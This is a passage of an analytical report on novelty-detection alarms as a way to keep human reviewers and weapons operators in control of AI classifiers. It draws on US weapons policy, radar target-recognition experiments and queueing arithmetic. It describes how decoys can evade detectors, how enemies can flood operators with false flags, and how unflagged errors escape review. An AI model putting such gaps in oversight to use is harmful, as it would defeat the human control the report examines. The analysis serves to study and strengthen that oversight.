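The wildlife result supports telling reviewers that the model has deferred. None of these experiments tested a notice that gave novelty as the reason. For the squirrel, such a notice might read, "This picture is unlike the training data. The model's answer may not apply." This is more informative than "deferred", but it could mislead reviewers if most flags are false. Adding how often such flags have marked an error would give reviewers a better idea of what to expect.

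Whether to show reviewers the model's answer depends on how often it is right in flagged cases, which an operator can estimate by checking a sample. If it is usually wrong, as with new categories, reviewers should decide without it. The system can still reveal the answer afterwards, as Warmsley and colleagues did, and ask reviewers to look again if they disagree with it. This lets reviewers catch their own mistakes, although some will abandon a correct answer.

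When a case has several parts, a blank space or a short notice may not be enough. The clinical results suggest marking each withheld part "not assessed" and requiring a separate decision on it before the reviewer can finish. Jabbour and colleagues recommend training clinicians to remember that a deferred condition still needs their attention. Pesenti and colleagues propose warning reviewers that the deferred cases may be mostly of one kind. These remedies are easy to adopt but untested, and the knowledge check in the clinical study shows that an explanation can fail. An operator would have to test the exact notice on real reviewers, have some of them work without a model, and count missed problems and false alarms separately.

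## Could such alarms support human control of weapons?

A novelty alarm could give a weapon's operator a reason to stop or look again. But in tests on radar images of military vehicles, detectors flag many correct identifications and miss many wrong ones. In combat, enemies also want to fool the detector, and operators have very little time and may have no more information than the model.

### The rule on stopping or asking

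Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Both kinds must complete an engagement within a time, an area and other limits that match commanders' and operators' intentions. A weapon that can't do this must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

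The Department of Defense's 2012 version used "seek" instead of "obtain", and a weapon can seek input by sending a request that nobody answers. Other wording became weaker. Paul Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, points out that testing once had to "ensure" that weapons behave this way and now has to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do. Scharre adds that the limit on area is new, and that the text allows further environmental and operational limits.

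The 2023 wording may no longer be current. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an article from the news outlet NOTUS, put the deadline at early September. In early December, it was unclear whether the department had issued the update.

The directive doesn't mention novelty alarms or say how a weapon should detect that it can no longer meet its operator's intentions. A clock can show that time has run out, and a navigation system can show that the weapon has left its area. Detecting that an object isn't what the operator meant to hit is harder, and a novelty alarm is one possible trigger for that case.

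Such alarms would support human control only partly, because a target can look familiar to the model and still fall outside the operator's intentions. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) describes a swarm of drones sent to attack a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the original order still covers a lone tank nearby. A novelty detector would not flag that tank, because it looks just like the tanks in the training data.

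### Unknown vehicles in radar images

Much of the public research on military target recognition uses MSTAR, a collection of synthetic aperture radar images of ten types of ground vehicle. Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes recorded along a flight path into a picture. In *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Inkawhich (2023) of the US Air Force Research Laboratory tested whether a classifier could detect vehicle types it had not been trained on.

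A network first learned general features from about 100,000 unlabelled radar images, 90% showing ships and none showing the MSTAR vehicles. A small classifier then learned seven of the ten MSTAR vehicle types from a few examples of each, and the other three served as novel inputs. The choice of vehicles varied between runs, and the results are averages over 250 runs. The detector used softmax confidence with a temperature of 100 and withheld the classifier's answer when confidence was too low.

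Inkawhich also tried outlier exposure, reusing the 100,000 unlabelled images as the outliers. The table shows the AUROC with 25 training examples per vehicle type.

| Novel inputs | Ordinary training | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown vehicle types | 81.7% | 84.0% |
| Simulated radar images, three backgrounds | 52.5–68.3% | 87.2–97.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 22.2% | 95.8% |
| Random noise | 21.3% | 99.5% |

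After ordinary training, the classifier was usually more confident about random noise than about real vehicles it knew. Outlier exposure fixed this almost completely but hardly helped with unknown vehicles, which resemble the known ones and matter most here.

Unknown vehicles were also easier to detect when the classifier had more examples of the known ones. With outlier exposure, the AUROC rose from 56% with one example of each known type to 76% with ten and 84% with 25. A military with only a few images of an enemy's equipment would therefore have a weak alarm as well as a weak classifier.

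A change of viewing angle caused a further problem. The training images showed vehicles from 17 degrees above the horizontal. When Inkawhich showed the classifier known vehicles from 30 degrees, their scores overlapped heavily with those of unknown vehicles. A threshold that caught most unknown vehicles would therefore also flag most known ones seen from the steeper angle. Many of the flagged answers would be correct, since a classifier of four vehicle types still identified about 81% of the vehicles correctly from that angle.

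### Do the flags mark wrong identifications?

In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) directly compared flags with errors. The team, mostly from US Navy and Air Force laboratories, trained networks on simulated radar images of the ten MSTAR vehicles with heavy random noise added. They used the nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of images like those in training. The table gives the range across four networks, which they chose to represent different levels of accuracy.

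| Test images | Flagged | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, from a steeper angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of small objects, and pure noise | 100% | – |

The detector flagged far more of the clean simulated images than of the real ones, although the networks identified the clean ones more accurately. One network correctly identified 92% of the clean images that the detector flagged but only 83% of those it passed, so an operator who reviewed the flagged images would have been checking the more reliable answers.

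Rainey and colleagues conclude that novelty detection can't stand in for a measure of the model's performance. That is slightly too strong for the real images, where the flags did help to locate errors. The published counts imply that the detector flagged 16% to 32% of the real images, and that these included 23% to 56% of the networks' errors. This is 1.5 to 1.7 times as many errors as an operator would find by checking the same number of images at random. But the networks also misidentified 8% to 24% of the images that the detector didn't flag.

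The networks were small, and the radar images showed a small collection of vehicles under controlled conditions. The steep-angle test had only 114 images of two vehicle types. A modern military system may do much better, but it would also have to handle vehicles, weather and terrain that MSTAR doesn't include.

The results suggest that a detector may be more useful for monitoring a whole deployment than for judging single targets. The directive requires officials to verify, before they approve certain autonomous weapons for use, that somebody will monitor changes in "operational environment, data inputs, and use" that could cause failures. In this experiment, a hundred images like the training data should produce one or two flags, while a hundred real ones would produce 16 to 32, so a commander would notice the difference within the first hundred images. The right response would be to retest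 the system under the new conditions, because a high flag rate doesn't show how accurate the system still is. For example, the clean simulated images raised even more flags but caused few errors.

### Decoys, poor images and lost links

In war, adversaries will design some novel inputs to get past the detector, but the novel inputs in these tests were not designed to do so. The directive requires weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries" and lists decoys and spoofing among the causes of failure.

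The more closely a decoy resembles a real target, the less likely the detector is to flag it. An inflatable tank that produces the right radar echo is novel to the model, since the training data contained no inflatable tanks, but its features and score match those of a real tank. A high average detection rate offers little protection, because an enemy who discovers one kind of decoy that the detector always misses will build only that kind.

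An enemy can also exploit the alarm. If a flag makes a weapon stop, welding odd shapes onto a vehicle may protect it. If a flag calls an operator, the enemy can scatter strange but harmless objects to keep the operator busy while ordinary-looking targets pass without review. Lowering the threshold to catch more disguises makes this second tactic easier.

When a flag does reach the operator, it may come with no new information. The radar images in Rainey and colleagues' experiment measured 64 by 64 pixels. An operator who sees only the same image may identify the vehicle no better than the model did. Similarly, people shown wildlife pictures did no better than guessing on the ones the models got wrong. The operator needs information the model lacks, such as data from a second sensor, a report from troops nearby, or the locations of friendly and civilian vehicles.

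A request for human review may also never reach an operator. Just Security reports that Russia's V2U, a drone that searches for a target and then dives into it, can operate where jamming blocks radio control. In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final groups of targets, but the drones could continue on their own after losing the signal. Such a weapon can't request review when it has no signal, which is also when it operates most autonomously.

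### Two flags a minute

Suppose a system raises two flags a minute and an operator needs 45 seconds to examine each. Every minute brings 90 seconds of work, so one operator can't keep up. After 15 minutes the operator has examined 20 flags and ten are waiting, so a new one will wait seven and a half minutes, by which time the target will often have moved.

A second operator brings the workload down to 75% of the time available, but flags can still queue because they arrive unevenly. In the standard queueing model, where flags arrive at random and some take much longer to examine than others, the average wait is:

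| Operators | Share of time each is busy | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overloaded | Grows without limit |
| 2 | 75% | 58 seconds |
| 3 | 50% | 7 seconds |

Two flags a minute is not an extreme rate, since a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate produces that many from 40 familiar objects a minute. At the false-alarm rates that Rainey and colleagues found on real images, six to 13 vehicles a minute would produce two flags.

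Operators could keep up by spending less time on each flag, but an operator who gives an uncertain radar image only a few seconds is more likely to approve whatever the system outputs, or to reject everything if most flags have been false. Quick review worked in the Air Force experiments with cats and dogs, where people could check each answer at a glance.

A team designing such a system can start with how many flags its operators can review, then set the detector's threshold to match. An operator who spends 30 minutes of each hour on flags, at 45 seconds per flag, can review 40 an hour. If the system meets 600 objects an hour, the detector can flag at most one in 15. The team then has to measure how many wrong identifications pass at that threshold and decide whether that number is acceptable. If it isn't, the team needs to add operators, assign fewer weapons to each operator or slow the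 mission.

### When nobody answers

Every such alarm needs a default action in case no reviewer answers in time. For an offensive strike, holding fire is usually safer, because the strike can often wait and a mistaken attack on a bus can't be undone. But holding fire can also be dangerous, because the target may be firing on friendly troops, and a munition already in flight will still land somewhere.

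Missile defence is different, because holding fire may let the missile hit a ship with people on board. Let p be the probability that the object is a real threat or a valid target, W the loss from a wrong engagement, and M the loss from failing to engage a real one. Firing has an expected loss of (1 − p)W and holding fire has one of pM, so firing has the lower expected loss when

p > W / (W + M)

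If a wrong strike is ten times as bad as a missed chance, the system should fire only when p, the probability that the target is genuine, is above 91%. But if letting a missile through is ten times as bad as shooting down a harmless object, it should fire whenever p is above 9%. These weights are illustrative, and the law of war forbids some attacks regardless of the weights.

A novelty flag means that the model's estimate of p may be unreliable. Suppose the true value could be anywhere from 30% to 90%. Across that whole range, the right default is to withhold the strike but to fire the missile defence, so the same flag leads to opposite defaults. But if the incoming object could be an airliner, W may be as large as M. The dividing line is then 50%, which is inside the range, so neither default is safe and only better information would help.

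The directive partly reflects the difference. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they fire only at equipment. It also states that reducing failures doesn't mean "never engaging targets".

The exemption covers the senior approvals but not the requirement to stop or ask. Read literally, that requirement means a missile-defence system that treats novelty as a reason to ask must hold fire until somebody answers, which could let an unfamiliar enemy missile through. Designers could avoid this by using the flag differently in each setting. After a flag, a strike weapon would need the operator's consent to continue, while a missile-defence system would alert the operator and proceed unless the operator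 vetoed the engagement. The directive's definition of a supervised weapon allows the veto arrangement, since it requires only that the operator can step in before the damage becomes unacceptable. A veto gives the operator less control than a consent requirement does, and possibly none if the interceptor launches within seconds.

### Practicable supervision or nominal control?

Supporters can argue that such alarms make supervision possible where it otherwise wouldn't be. Just Security quotes the arms company Anduril on "teams of low-cost autonomous systems under the command of a single human operator". If those systems meet 40 objects a minute and each takes a person 45 seconds to examine, checking them all would take at least 30 people, while checking only the 5% that raise a flag would take two. On this view, an operator who studies a few doubtful cases exercises more judgement than one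 who approves 40 proposals a minute without reading them.

Critics can reply that a person examines only the engagements that the alarm flags. If a quarter of the unflagged identifications are wrong, as with the weakest of Rainey and colleagues' four networks, the operator's review of flagged cases will not catch those errors, however careful it is. The organisation could still report that a human supervised the whole operation, and the operator might take the blame for an attack that the system never flagged.

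The directive's standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", doesn't settle the dispute because, according to Just Security, the phrase has no agreed definition. The US government said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the circumstances. Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomes some of the directive's added design and review requirements, but objects that it leaves key terms ambiguous and still allows officials to waive certain senior reviews.

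An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the wording other governments use. Britain calls for "appropriate human oversight", NATO for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and 42 states jointly argued for "meaningful human control" in September 2025. An operator who sees only flagged cases could plausibly satisfy the first two standards. The third is harder to meet, because the operator would not know about engagements that raised no flag.

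The directive's categories support the critics on one point. A weapon that attacks unflagged targets no operator has selected is autonomous, no matter how often it refers flagged targets to an operator. Adding an alarm doesn't make such a weapon semi-autonomous, so it doesn't exempt the weapon from senior approval on that ground.

Whether an alarm adds human control depends on what it replaces. Having a person review flagged targets adds some control, even with a weak detector, if the weapon would otherwise attack without any human check, but it removes control over unflagged targets if an operator would otherwise have approved every one. Just Security reports that some weapons are technically able to choose and attack targets alone, and wait for a person only because policy requires it. Anduril's Altius drones reportedly work this way, with the operator making the final decision on each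 target. A military under pressure could limit the operator's decisions to flagged targets without changing the weapon.

In an office, random checks of unflagged cases can reveal what a detector misses. Such checks are harder to use with weapons, because a check after an attack comes too late for the people it hit. The checks have to take place either before firing, which leaves less time for flagged cases, or in exercises with known targets. These exercises could include decoys from a team that has studied the detector, jammed links, and wrong identifications that raise no flag. The military could then compare how many mistaken attacks operators stop with and without the alarm.
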